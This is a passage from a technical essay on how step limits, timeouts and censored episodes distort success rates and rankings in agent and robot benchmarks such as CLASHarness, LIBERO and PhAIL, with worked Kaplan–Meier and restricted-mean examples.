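The step limit hardly affects Claude Opus 5, which stops by itself after about 11 steps. Much about the Gemini models remains unclear from the recorded runs.

Lai and colleagues then ran some models with larger budgets. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is not among the 15 models in their main ranking, passed 12.8% of the tasks with 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60. Claude Opus 5 gained less than two points between 20 and 40 steps, reaching about 27%. It led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points at 20 steps and trailed it by about two at 40. The results show that the 12-point lead depended on the step limit, but they don't establish that Gemini 3.8 Flash is better at 40 steps, because a two-point gap is within the sampling error for 600 tasks.

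A score of 12.8% would have put Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead of only three of the 15 models in the main ranking. The researchers call its low score "an artifact of horizon truncation rather than a lack of reasoning capability". The cost per solved task supports this reading. It fell from $4.44 to $3.50 when the step budget rose from 20 to 40, because the number of solved tasks more than doubled while the cost of an attempt rose by only about 80%.

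The main ranking compares models that had different step limits. GPT-6 Astra comes first with 28.7%, but it took 26 steps on average, so it must have had a limit above 20, unlike the other 14 models. Half of its successful runs took 26 steps or more. Re-scoring its runs at step 20 would probably remove at least about half of its successes, leaving a pass rate of around 14% or less, ahead of only about three other models. However, GPT-6 Astra might have worked faster if it had known it had only 20 steps, so the re-scored figure could be much too low. Both rankings are therefore poor evidence of how it would compare under a common 20-step limit.

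For Claude Opus 5, by contrast, the first set of runs gave too low an estimate of the second. Only three of its 600 runs failed at the 20-step limit, so continuing them could have raised its pass rate by at most half a point. Yet the pass rate rose by more than a point when the researchers ran the agent again with 40 steps. The extra gain may be chance, since two runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash at the same limit differed by 1.6 points, partly because different models judged them. Or the agent may have investigated more thoroughly because it knew it had more steps. In either case, the upper bound in the table applies only to continuing the recorded runs, and a new set of runs can score above it.

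A tight step limit can also distort comparisons between settings of one model. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 3.0% at high effort. The researchers attribute the drop to long deliberation that crowded out useful actions within the 20 steps. At high effort, the model ran out of steps and failed in 89% of the tasks, so the result does not show whether more reasoning would still hurt with a looser limit.

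### Near misses and other failures at the limit

The results of these experiments differ widely on whether agents that reached the step limit were close to success. Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its pass rate in CLASHarness, while even the best conversion rate in WORLDBENCH was about one run in 18.

*EpiBench* (2026) shows that raising the step limit can improve success up to a point and then make little difference. Its agents answer a series of questions about scientific papers that they must find and read with tools. The researchers allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question. Between 5 and 10 calls, the success rate rose for all the models tested, and the share of failures caused by the limit dropped sharply. Between 10 and 15 calls, that share fell only a little further and success hardly changed. The researchers attribute most of the remaining failures to problems such as misreading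 figures or failing to combine evidence.

Raising the step limit can reduce the number of failures at the limit without increasing the number of successes. An agent that runs out of calls while looking for a paper might find it with five more calls, then misread its main figure. The evaluator would still count the run as a failure, but in a different category. To find out how many of the runs that hit the limit were near misses, the evaluator has to compare the change in successes with the change in failures at the limit.

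In EpiBench, an agent that runs out of steps gets one last chance to answer from what it has found, so reaching the limit is not an automatic failure. But an episode counts as successful only if every answer in it is correct. If the limit caused 5% of answers to be wrong, independently of one another, it would cause at least one wrong answer in about 19% of four-question episodes. So a limit that rarely affects a single question can still have a large effect on the published success rate.

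The records sometimes show whether an agent was making progress when it ran out of steps. CLASHarness counted the steps each agent took after its last required action. Gemini 3.5 Flash at high effort took an average of 6.6 of its roughly 20 steps after that point, compared with 1.6 of about 16 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In a sample run from SceneActBench, an agent had twelve tool errors, rendered the scene thirteen times to check its work without correcting it, and still had not reproduced any of the required movement after 80 steps. Nothing in the record suggests that it was about to recover.

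Ranaldi and colleagues found that long runs succeeded less often for all nine of their models, a result that is harder to interpret. Agents may rarely recover after going off course. But difficult tasks also take longer and fail more often, so the same pattern would appear even if many agents did recover. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by having agents continue a recorded run that has already gone wrong.

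### Which limit ended the episode

An agent that has used its whole step budget has had its full number of attempts, but an agent that times out may have spent much of its time waiting for a server, as can happen under Inspect's plain time limit. Evaluators should therefore record the two cases separately.

In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), agents answer medical questions by querying a database. An agent scores zero if it uses all 20 of its turns without giving a valid answer. Each tool call is also limited to 120 seconds, not counting time in the queue. A call that exceeds this limit uses up a turn but does not end the episode, and the agent receives a timeout message and can try a different query.

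*PAST-Bench* scores timed-out episodes as zero but does not give every agent the same time limit. One comparison runs the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, inside several agent programs. Most of these have a 300-second timeout and a limit of 30, 50 or 100 iterations or recursive calls. Another, Agent-Zero, has a 1,200-second timeout. The programs also wait for different lengths of time before repeating a failed call to the model, which can leave less time for the task. If Agent-Zero scored higher than the others, the cause could be its design or its longer timeout.

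The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the benchmark does not rerun episodes that timed out or crashed. The problem is smaller in comparisons of an agent with and without its memory of earlier episodes, because both versions have the same limits. But a memory that slows the agent could still lower its score just by causing more timeouts.

Some benchmarks also stop agents that appear to be stuck. WORLDBENCH does so after five identical actions in a row. This saves money, but a stopped agent might still have succeeded. For example, some tasks in CLASHarness require an agent to wait for another process, so it might have good reason to check the same status five times. A run stopped by such a rule needs its own label too, because a larger step budget would not have changed its result.

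### When a larger budget can change the order

Suppose system B trails system A by g points at some limit. B can overtake A at a higher limit only if its success rate rises by over g points more than A's. If the longer runs continue the recorded ones and every success remains a success, B's gain cannot exceed the share of its runs that failed at the limit. B therefore cannot overtake A if that share is smaller than g.

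In CLASHarness, GPT-5.6 Terra trails Claude Opus 5 by 5.2 points and failed at the step limit in 1.3% of its runs, so continuing those runs could not put it ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol trails by 0.7 points and failed there in 1.2% of its runs, so it could overtake Opus 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash trails by 4.8 points, but 40.7% of its runs were unresolved, so almost any ranking is possible.

A pair that fails this check may still keep the same order. In WORLDBENCH, Gemini 3.5 Flash trailed GPT-4o by 4 points at 30 steps, and 25% of its runs had reached the limit, which left more than enough unfinished runs to close the gap. Over the next 20 steps, it narrowed the gap by only half a point. The check also can't detect whether agents would behave differently from the start under another limit. Testing that requires new runs.

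Much of the difference between the benchmarks seems to come from how generous their step limits are. WORLDBENCH allows 30 steps, which is at least six times the length of its reference solutions, not counting the steps needed to switch between apps. CLASHarness allows 20 steps, only 1.1 to 2.9 times the length of its reference solutions, so an agent that explores thoroughly can easily run out. The camera task in SceneActBench has no natural stopping point, because the agent can keep refining its answer. This explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on three benchmarks that tested different models. It still suggests an easy precaution, which is to compare the step limit with the length of a known solution before running any agents.

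A success rate measured under a step limit is better evidence of whether an agent would eventually finish when few of its failed runs were cut off. GPT-6 Astra failed 428 tasks in CLASHarness, but only six of those runs ended at the step limit. In nearly all the others, it stopped on its own with required work missing, and a higher limit would not have made it continue. Its eventual success rate in the setup tested was therefore at most about 30%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash at high effort, the recorded runs are consistent with an eventual success rate anywhere from 3% to 92%.

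Testing higher limits narrows this range only up to the highest limit tested. In WORLDBENCH, few additional runs succeed between steps 30 and 50. This makes a large rise soon afterwards unlikely, but some runs could still succeed at step 200. In EpiBench, the flat stretch covers only five tool calls.

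## Timeouts and holding a goal in robot benchmarks

Step limits affect robot benchmarks as much as software benchmarks. A robot can also reach its goal and then lose it, for example by dropping the cup it has just lifted, so its score depends on when the evaluator stops the episode and which steps the evaluator checks.

### The step limits of LIBERO

LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. Most evaluations use four of its suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with ten tasks each. The time limits for these tasks vary widely between evaluators.

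RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, the guide to an open-source robot-learning toolkit, sets a minimum time limit for each suite based on the longest demonstration in the training data. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) stays close to these minimums, while *MiniWAM* (2026) allows much more time. LoongForge's *LIBERO Evaluation*, the guide to another toolkit, recommends 800 steps for the X-VLA model on every suite.

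| Step limits | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLinf, minimum | 220 | 280 | 300 | 520 |
| RLinf, sample settings | 240 or 480 | 280 or 512 | 320 or 512 | 520 |
| *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* | 280 | 280 | 300 | 520 |
| *MiniWAM* | 400 | 400 | 400 | 700 |
| LoongForge, for X-VLA | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Other evaluations fall in between. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) allows 600 steps on the Long suite, and *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) allows 720 steps on LIBERO. At the simulator's default rate of 20 steps per second, an Object task can last 14 seconds in one evaluation and 40 in another.

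Some of this variation arises because robot models differ in how often they issue commands and in what each command does. But that doesn't explain all of it. RLinf's *MolmoAct2 Evaluation* allows only 240 steps on the Object suite, 40 fewer than RLinf's own minimum. The longest demonstration in that suite takes 254 steps, so a robot that copied it perfectly would run out of time.

Some published step limits are only for quick tests. LoongForge's *Offline Evaluation* shows a limit of 300 steps in a sample file that runs one episode of one task. LoongForge's other guide warns that results from such runs are not success rates and asks for results over a full suite. RLinf's full evaluation covers about 500 starting positions per suite. Hugging Face's *LIBERO*, a guide for LeRobot users, recommends ten episodes for each of the 40 tasks, averaged over three random seeds, but gives no step limit.

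### How much the limit matters on LIBERO

A longer time limit can make little difference for the strongest models. Hugging Face measured an average success rate of 97.5% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Continuing the failed episodes could have raised that rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Cutoffs can affect a weaker model's success rate much more. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tests a model whose episodes can end when their text and images fill its 256,000-token context. One version, trained only on LIBERO, succeeded in 61.4% of Goal episodes and 53.2% of Long episodes. The context limit ended 19% of its Goal episodes and 33% of its Long episodes. If all of those counted as failures, they made up about half of its failures on Goal and 70% on Long. Without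 the limit, its success rates could have been as high as 80% on Goal and 86% on Long.

*ActMem-VLA* (2026) used two sets of step limits on LIBERO-Mem, a related benchmark meant to test whether a robot remembers what it has already done. Under the standard limit of 600 steps, π0.5 succeeded almost every time on several of the ten tasks, although it has no memory. The researchers explain that a robot can meet the success condition by repeating a cycle of actions. They then gave each task its own limit, capped at 600 steps. Under these limits, their model, which has a memory, succeeded in 80.8% of episodes, compared with 65.2% for π0.5. On one task, the rates were 85.6% and 40.0%.

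The tighter limits revealed a difference in ability that the standard limit had partly hidden, but they only indirectly catch a robot that keeps cycling. Suppose the task is to lift a cup twice and then leave it on the table. A robot that would keep lifting the cup forever passes if the episode ends after the second lift, and a tighter limit fails that robot only if it is slow. The evaluator could catch it directly by requiring the cup to stay on the table afterwards.

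Changing the limit may also change the test. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a bug report that the order of LIBERO starting positions in LeRobot depends on when episodes end. A longer limit could then give later episodes different starting positions, so scores from before and after the change would come from different tests. Hugging Face's guide describes how to run two models on the same episodes by using the same seed and fixed starting positions, and by running all episodes of a task in a single batch.

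### Success at any time and success at the last step

RLinf reports `success_once`, the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds at least once. This is the finish obligation, F *done*. Some simulators, including ManiSkill, also report success at the end, which requires the goal to hold at the last step. In LTLf, settle and recover are equivalent, and both mean that the goal holds at the last step.

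Suppose a robot must hold a cube above a table. It lifts the cube at step 5, drops it at step 8, lifts it again at step 11 and is still holding it at step 12.

| Horizon | Lifted at any step | Lifted at the last step | Lifted for four steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | fail | fail | fail |
| 7 | pass | pass | fail |
| 10 | pass | fail | fail |
| 12 | pass | pass | fail |

On the same recorded episodes, success at any time can't be lower than success at the end. The difference is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal but had lost it by the horizon.

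The two measures can differ only if the episode continues after the first success. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, as in many LIBERO evaluations, the simulator stops as soon as the robot succeeds. The first successful step is also the last step, so the measures always agree. In the example, the episode would end at step 5 and the drop would never happen. One of RLinf's sample configurations sets the simulator to ignore terminations, which should let episodes continue after a success. But `success_once` would still count an episode as a success if the robot later dropped the cube.

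Some repairs in *Incident-Arena* didn't last, and scoring the agents when they declared the job finished could have raised the overall pass rate by about 26 percentage points. Robots may reach a goal and then lose it more or less often than those repairs failed.

The success condition can catch some drops. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, in which a robot placed a pitcher inside a cabinet, but the pitcher tipped and fell out once the robot let go. The run counted as a failure, presumably because the condition did not accept the pitcher while the robot was still holding it. Such a condition prevents a run from passing before the robot lets go, but it doesn't show that the object will stay in place afterward.

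A test of settling must specify how long the goal has to hold, as the bounded settle formulas discussed earlier do. The evaluator has to keep the simulator running after the first success and check that the goal holds for, say, five seconds. At 20 steps per second, this means allowing 100 steps after the deadline for reaching the goal.

The evaluator also has to say whether the robot's model stays in control during the holding time. A model still in control may knock over what it has just built, but without it the test shows only that the objects stay where the robot left them. The model in *Vision-Predictor-Action* can signal that it has finished. This signal was designed to end the episode, but in the experiments it had no effect, and only LIBERO's own success condition counted. The two-camera version succeeded in 40% of 200 episodes, but this figure doesn't show whether the model could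 detect when to stop. A holding test with the model still in control would help to show that, because a robot that doesn't detect success may keep moving and undo its work.

### Ten timed-out runs and a second attempt

Shen and colleagues built RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which one model moves the robot and a second, GPT-6 Astra, watches the robot's progress. If the robot stalls, GPT-6 Astra can reword the instruction or briefly take control. The first model succeeded in 115 of 200 kitchen scenes on its own and in 141 with supervision.

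Ten supervised runs originally ended as failures because planning exceeded the 180-second timeout. The researchers reran these scenes with a 600-second timeout and two succeeded, which raised the total from 139 to 141.

They point out that these were all the runs that had ended on a planning timeout, so they did not select them by outcome. But a rerun gives the robot a fresh attempt instead of continuing the interrupted one, and a fresh attempt may succeed by chance. The researchers also reran the first model without supervision, repeating the original instruction at regular intervals, and it succeeded on 17 of the 85 scenes it had failed before. That 20% success rate, the same as two in ten, suggests how often a fresh attempt succeeds by chance.

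The comparison is rough because the supervised and unsupervised systems differ, but it means the two extra successes are only weak evidence that the longer timeout helped. Rerunning the ten scenes under both timeouts would have been a better test, and continuing the interrupted runs from a saved state would have been better still.

The timeouts hardly affect the study's main conclusion. Supervision adds 12 percentage points with the original scores and 13 with the reruns, and it would have added 17 if all ten runs had succeeded. The researchers' decision to leave 50 further scenes out of the main comparison, made after seeing the results for those scenes, had a larger effect. Including them reduces the gain from 13 points to 10.8.

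These were limits on planning time. The study also has some evidence about the step limit. In an earlier evaluation, the first model worked alone and failed in 893 of 2,413 episodes. From a sample of 193 failures, Shen and colleagues estimate that in 3.7% of failures the robot was still making progress when it reached the step limit. If all of those episodes had succeeded with more time, the success rate would have risen by only about 1.4 percentage points.

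The effect of a longer limit could be larger than that, because the reviewers classified each failure by its first visible error. If a robot dropped an item early and was about to pick it up again when time ran out, the reviewers would have recorded the drop as the cause.

Supervision also leaves the robot fewer steps of its own, because takeovers count toward the same step limit. In 11 of the 200 scenes, the robot succeeded alone but failed with supervision. In two of these, the first takeover used about half of the allowed steps, so a higher limit might have prevented the failure.

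### When a longer limit seems to lower the score

As with software agents, a longer limit can lower the score if the robot undoes its work before a final check, if it has access to the limit and acts less efficiently, or if new runs do worse by chance. Two studies report a small drop at their longest limits, and chance may explain both.

*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reflective Test-Time Planning, a method in which the robot's model reviews its mistakes and updates itself during the episode. In one experiment, a simulated arm had to fit 6 to 10 objects into a cupboard, and the score was the share of objects placed in any compartment.

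| Step limit | Objects placed |
|---|---|
| 30 | 51.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% |
| 100 | 59.4% |

The robot often ran out of time before placing every object, which explains the increase between 30 and 50 steps. The researchers attribute the later decrease to less decisive exploration and to errors that build up over a longer episode. But the robot could have been less decisive from the start only if it knew the limit, and the prompt they describe doesn't include it, so its first 50 steps should be similar under both limits.

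Later errors could still lower the score if the robot moved objects it had already placed correctly. But the decrease is only 0.6 percentage points, and the researchers give no margin of error.

The same paper reports another apparent decrease. When the researchers tripled the step limit on a set of household tasks for a version without the new method, its average success rate went from 8.79% to 8.46%. The percentages for the four task categories are consistent with 175 tasks in total. If that is the total, the robot succeeded on 15 tasks both times, with one fewer success among 34 tasks in one category and one more among 63 in another. The average fell only because it gives each category equal weight. The researchers report that the robot kept repeating failed actions, and the extra steps brought no net gain.

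The second study, *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has agents explore simulated rooms to answer questions, such as whether an object is inside a container or behind it. It tested Gemini 3.1 with limits from 5 to 50 steps. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 15 to 20 steps, was nearly flat after 30, and fell slightly after 40. The paper suggests that longer exploration adds redundant or conflicting views and can delay the answer.

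This explanation doesn't fit the way the episodes work. An episode ends when the agent answers, and the step limit isn't in the published prompt. An agent that answers by step 40 should therefore behave the same whether the limit is 40 or 50. The longer limit could only add answers from agents that had not yet given one. The small drop is more likely due to chance, unless the agents learned the limit some other way or had to guess when they reached it. The levelling off is better supported, though only for one model.

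### An order that holds while the gaps change

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the limit in *EmbodiedCLBench* to see whether it changed the ranking of three methods. The benchmark tests whether agents can use experience from simple household tasks to complete harder ones. At each step the agent chooses an action from a list, and a precomputed map of the environment determines what happens next.

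The harder tasks take at least 12 steps, and the standard limit is 15. The researchers tested one agent without practice, with full records of two practice tasks, and with its own written summary of those tasks. The table gives its success rates at two step limits.

| Step limit | No practice | Full records | Written summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 15% | 7% |
| 15 | 8% | 44% | 33% |

All three success rates kept rising as the step limit increased to 18, the longest tested, and their ranking never changed. But the gap between full records and no practice grew from 15 percentage points at 12 steps to 36 points at 15 steps. At 12 steps, the agent had to follow a shortest path, so a single unnecessary action made it fail.

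Huang and colleagues conclude that extra steps can't replace experience. Their results support this only for limits of 12 to 18 steps, and an agent without practice might still catch up if it had 50. They also varied the limit for only one combination of agent program and language model. At the standard limit, another agent program with the same language model did slightly better with the written summary (38%) than with the full records (35%). So the ranking of these two methods can depend on the agent program, although it was the same at every step limit tested.

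## Treating unfinished episodes as censored times

Testing agents at several limits gives their success rates only at those limits. If the evaluator records when each episode succeeded, one set of runs gives the success rate at every limit up to the longest, provided the agents don't adapt to the limit.

Suppose two robot policies (programs that control a robot's movements) each attempt a task in ten episodes of up to 90 seconds. Policy A succeeds after 8, 12, 15, 19, 24 and 28 seconds and does not succeed in its other four episodes. Policy B succeeds after 22, 29, 41, 48, 55, 63, 70, 78 and 88 seconds and runs out of time once. The time-to-success curve, F(t), is the share of episodes that have succeeded by time t.

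| Time | 15 s | 30 s | 45 s | 60 s | 75 s | 90 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Policy B | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

A's curve rises quickly to 60% and then stays flat. B's starts rising later but keeps going, reaching A's level at 63 seconds and passing it at 70. A published success rate is a single point on such a curve. A leads by 40 percentage points with a 30-second limit, but B leads by 30 with a 90-second limit.

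### Censored times and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

A's four unfinished episodes are censored at 90 seconds, so the evaluator knows only that success would have taken longer than that, if it came at all. Under LTL3, the obligation to finish is "inconclusive" in these episodes, and censoring adds a record of how long the evaluator watched. The term "censored" comes from fields such as medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) uses the standard notation, which records when observation of each case ended and whether the event had happened by then.

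The Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958, computes a time-to-success curve from such records. At each time tᵢ when some episode succeeds, let nᵢ be the number of episodes still running just before and dᵢ the number that succeed. Then

F(t) = 1 − the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all tᵢ up to t.

In the next example, ten episodes of one policy stop at different times because the lab needed the robot for other work.

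| Time | Still running | What happens | Share that continue | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 10 | 2 succeed | 8/10 | 20% |
| 30 s | 8 | 3 stopped | – | 20% |
| 40 s | 5 | 1 succeeds | 4/5 | 36% |
| 50 s | 4 | 2 stopped | – | 36% |
| 60 s | 2 | 1 succeeds | 1/2 | 68% |
| 90 s | 1 | 1 stopped | – | 68% |

The estimate at 90 seconds is 68%, although only four of the ten episodes succeeded. Counting the stopped episodes as failures would give 40%, and leaving them out would give 100%. The estimator instead redistributes each stopped episode's weight among those still running. Only two are left by 60 seconds, so a single success adds 32 percentage points. The late part of such a curve can therefore depend on very few episodes.

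If all episodes stop at the same cutoff, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is just the share of episodes that have not yet succeeded. With four successes in ten episodes, for example, the fractions cancel to leave 6/10 (8/10 × 7/8 × 6/7). For A and B, the curve therefore matches the one in the first table, and it ends at 90 seconds because no episode runs longer than that.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is more useful for recovery, because recovery time is measured from the start of each fault. With a fixed deadline, the evaluator had to leave out the faults closest to the cut, but Kaplan–Meier can use them for as long as they were observed. In *SRE-Marathon*, the fault that disappeared two minutes after Claude Code's correct rollback would count as censored instead of failed.

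### Failures that no extra time could repair

Some episodes stop because success has become impossible, for example when a robot knocks the object off the table. Treating such an episode as censored would pass its weight to episodes that can still succeed. The evaluator should instead give it an infinite time to success, so that it stays in the count of episodes still running.

Suppose the three episodes that stopped at 30 seconds in the second table ended this way. The count then includes eight episodes at 40 seconds instead of five, and five at 60 seconds instead of two. This lowers the estimate at 90 seconds from 68% to 44%.

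### Restricted mean survival time

An average time to success is infinite if even one episode never succeeds. The restricted mean survival time avoids this by capping every time at some value τ. It equals the area between the curve and 100%, from time 0 to τ:

RMST(τ) = ∫₀^τ (1 − F(t)) dt.

A shorter time is better here, unlike in medicine. With times capped at 90 seconds, A's mean is 46.6 seconds and B's is 58.4, so A does better on capped time, even though B has the higher success rate on the same episodes at the same limit.

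Which policy looks better also depends on the cap. If neither policy had any further successes, a cap of 240 seconds would give A a mean of 106.6 seconds and B a mean of 73.4. B would have the lower mean once the cap passed about 129 seconds, because each additional second of the cap adds four times as much to A's mean as to B's.

### PhAIL: four policies and a human

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), short for Physical AI Leaderboard, presents a real-robot benchmark built around time-to-success curves. The benchmark comes from Positronic Robotics, which also wrote the software that runs the tests. The company wanted to assess robots as commercial operators do, with measures such as units handled per hour (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). None of the four policies in the study is the company's own, and it publishes video and sensor data for every episode.

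A robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. The policies are π0.5, GR00T N1.6, ACT and SmolVLA, all fine-tuned on the same 449 demonstrations. In 396 of the study's about 990 episodes, a person operated the same arm remotely. A scheduler picked the next policy at random, and the operator did not know which was running and could intervene only to stop the robot for safety.

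An episode contains several items, and the clock restarts after each successful placement. The robot gets 30 seconds per item, apparently pooled across the episode, so a slow start leaves less time for later items. The paper calls this about ten times the human pace, but its results give a human average of 10.5 seconds, so the allowance is about three times the human average. The 240 seconds in the results is the cap for the restricted mean, not the robot's time limit.

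Arkhangelskiy gives an infinite time to items lost outside the workspace, to items dropped inside it and not collected by the end of the episode, and to the placement that triggered a safety stop. An attempt that runs out of time is censored, because the robot was still working on it. The rule for dropped items partly undermines this distinction, because a dropped battery gets an infinite time even if the robot was about to pick it up when time ran out and might have succeeded in a longer episode.

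| | Placed within 30 s | Mean time, capped at 240 s | Speed relative to human | Chance of beating the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 47% | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| SmolVLA | – | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Human | – | 10.5 s | 100% | – |

The third column of figures is the human's capped mean divided by the policy's, computed for each object and then averaged. The last column is the probability that the policy places an item faster than the human does.

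GR00T leads on the first two measures, π0.5 on the third and ACT on the fourth. The changes between GR00T and π0.5 mean little, since no test in the study could distinguish them. ACT rises from third to first because it has more very fast placements, and only those can beat a human. It falls behind later, so its curve crosses the other two, as A's and B's curves cross each other. Compared directly with π0.5 or GR00T, ACT is faster about half the time.

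Arkhangelskiy also reports that the ranking can depend on the cap. As the cap rises from 30 to 240 seconds, units per hour fall and the mean time between failures rises. A policy with many failures loses more from a longer cap, as A did, and this difference can reverse a ranking even though the two opposite trends alone do not.

### Slow attempts and hard failures at the cap

Summaries computed at the cap do not distinguish infinite times from censored ones. The capped mean counts 240 seconds both for an item on the floor and for an item that the robot would have placed after 300 seconds. The paper calls 1 − F at the cap the hard-failure rate, but that share includes both kinds of item.

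Only an appendix counts the causes separately. The policies lost 3.5% to 5.7% of items outside the workspace. Timeouts were by far the most common way for an episode to end, accounting for 64% to 89% of episodes, while safety stops ended 0% to 12.2%. (The main results table gives different rates for safety stops, including 2.0% for ACT where the appendix has 0%.) The height of the curve alone doesn't show that timeouts dominate, so an evaluator deciding whether to extend the time limit needs these separate counts.

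### Do whole curves need fewer trials?

Arkhangelskiy says comparing whole curves takes roughly one-thirtieth as many trials as comparing success rates. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two curves. For A and B, this distance is 50 percentage points and occurs at 28 seconds, when A has succeeded six times and B once. In PhAIL, the test averages this distance over the four objects and estimates how often chance alone would produce an average that large.

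Arkhangelskiy simulated smaller studies by drawing from the recorded episodes. With 25 episodes per policy and object, the curve test distinguished GR00T from ACT in at least 80% of these studies. With 30, it did the same for π0.5 and ACT. Comparisons of the success rate at 30 or 60 seconds, or of the capped mean, detected a difference in fewer than 80% of studies for every pair among the top three policies. Averaged over all six pairs, with 30 episodes, the curve test detected a difference in 90% of studies, compared with 66% for the success rate at 60 seconds.

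The factor of thirty comes from a different calculation, which compares 25 to 45 episodes for the curve test with 600 to 1,500 for a test of success rates. But the 600 to 1,500 figure is for detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, while the average gaps between the curves were 12 to 18 points. It is also for one object, whereas the curve test combines four. The formula printed in the paper gives about 310 to 780, not 600 to 1,500. For a 15-point difference, the same formula gives about 85 if the two policies have different outcomes in a quarter of the trials.

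The simulated studies may also overstate how well the curve test detects differences, because they draw repeatedly from one set of records and so treat its chance differences as real. The test detected a difference between π0.5 and GR00T in 63% of the simulated studies with 30 episodes per object, but it found no significant difference in the full data, which has slightly more episodes.

The test still has the advantage of detecting a gap at any time. GR00T and ACT are only 7 points apart at 30 seconds, so an evaluator who had chosen that limit in advance would probably have missed their difference. But the test doesn't establish which policy is better. For A and B, the largest gap favours A, although B ends with more successes. Arkhangelskiy constructs three curves for which ranking by the largest gap would put the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the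 first.

The ranking is already dated. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that nine of the ten highest-ranked robot policies on its leaderboard in late November had come out in the preceding three months. The ranking also depends on the setup. GR00T completed more than π0.5 (57.8% to 51.1%) when the outer camera and the destination bin were on the same side, but less (35.6% to 45.0%) when they were on opposite sides.

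### Language-model agents over 20 steps

Survival curves can also show when agents break a rule. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either took a small reward, which ended the episode, or waited for a larger one. The study included 84,540 episodes with eight now-dated language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

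On average, 6.2% of the agents took the reward at the first opportunity and 17.6% took it at some point. The curves differed by model. GPT-4o mini rarely took the reward at any step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took it mostly within the first few steps, and Llama 3.1 8B did so both early and after step 14. At any given step, agents told to act as a child had 8.65 times the odds of taking it as agents told to act as an adult.

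The episodes of all the agents that held out ended at the same step, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate is just the share still waiting. These agents are censored only with respect to whether they would have given in later, because they did wait the 20 minutes the rules asked for. Their prompts also included a count of the minutes, so their behaviour near the end may not predict what they would have done in a longer episode.

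The paper reports a median time of 17 steps before an agent took the reward, which doesn't fit its other results. Over 82% of agents never took it, so half of all agents can't have taken it by step 17. The median can't be for only the agents that took the reward either, because the reported overall mean of 16.47 steps implies that those agents averaged less than five steps, which is too low for a median of 17. The figure may be an average of medians from the separate experimental conditions.

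### What a failed run costs

Two robot studies from 2026 handle failures without Kaplan–Meier. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that learns unfamiliar physics, such as how long glue takes to set, by experimenting in a simulator. A run succeeds only if the agent solves every task in it. For each budget b, the paper plots the share of runs that succeeded using at most b simulator steps in total. This is a time-to-success curve with simulator steps in place of time.

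An unsolved run never raises the curve, whether the agent used up its budget, gave up or burst a balloon it could not replace. EMPIRIC solved all 25 of its runs, and the three baselines solved 14 to 16. Liang and colleagues warn against judging efficiency by mean cost alone, because a failed run can lower the mean by ending early, as when a robot bursts its balloon after 200 steps.

*ACAP* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalizes failed runs so that failing quickly isn't rewarded. In ACAP, several AI agents control different parts of one robot at the same time, for example one for each arm. In the main study, which covers 25 combinations of task and robot, the penalty for a completed run is the time it took, and the penalty for an unsuccessful run is at least 30 minutes. A second study repeated six tasks and capped every penalty at 30 minutes. The table compares the rules, with the penalty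 on EMPIRIC's curve measured in minutes for convenience.

| Run | EMPIRIC's curve | ACAP, main study | ACAP, repeated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after 20 minutes | counts from 20 minutes on | 20 | 20 |
| Succeeds after 50 minutes | counts from 50 minutes on | 50 | 30 |
| Fails after 5 minutes | never counts | 30 | 30 |
| Fails after 50 minutes | never counts | 50 | 30 |

The rule in ACAP's main study penalizes failing after 5 minutes less than succeeding after 50, so a policy could improve its score by giving up on any task likely to take more than 30 minutes. The rule for repeated tasks scores these two outcomes equally. It is a restricted mean with a 30-minute cap, so, like PhAIL's, it does not distinguish slow successes from failures.

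The choice affects the size of the main result. He and colleagues report that ACAP reduced the mean time by 28.2%, from 19.04 minutes with a single agent to 13.67. The single agent averaged 55 minutes on one flower-arranging task and 38 on preparing a hotel tray. Capping every run at 30 minutes would lower the single agent's overall mean to at most 17.7 minutes. ACAP completed every run within 30 minutes, so its mean would not change, and the reduction would be at most 23%.

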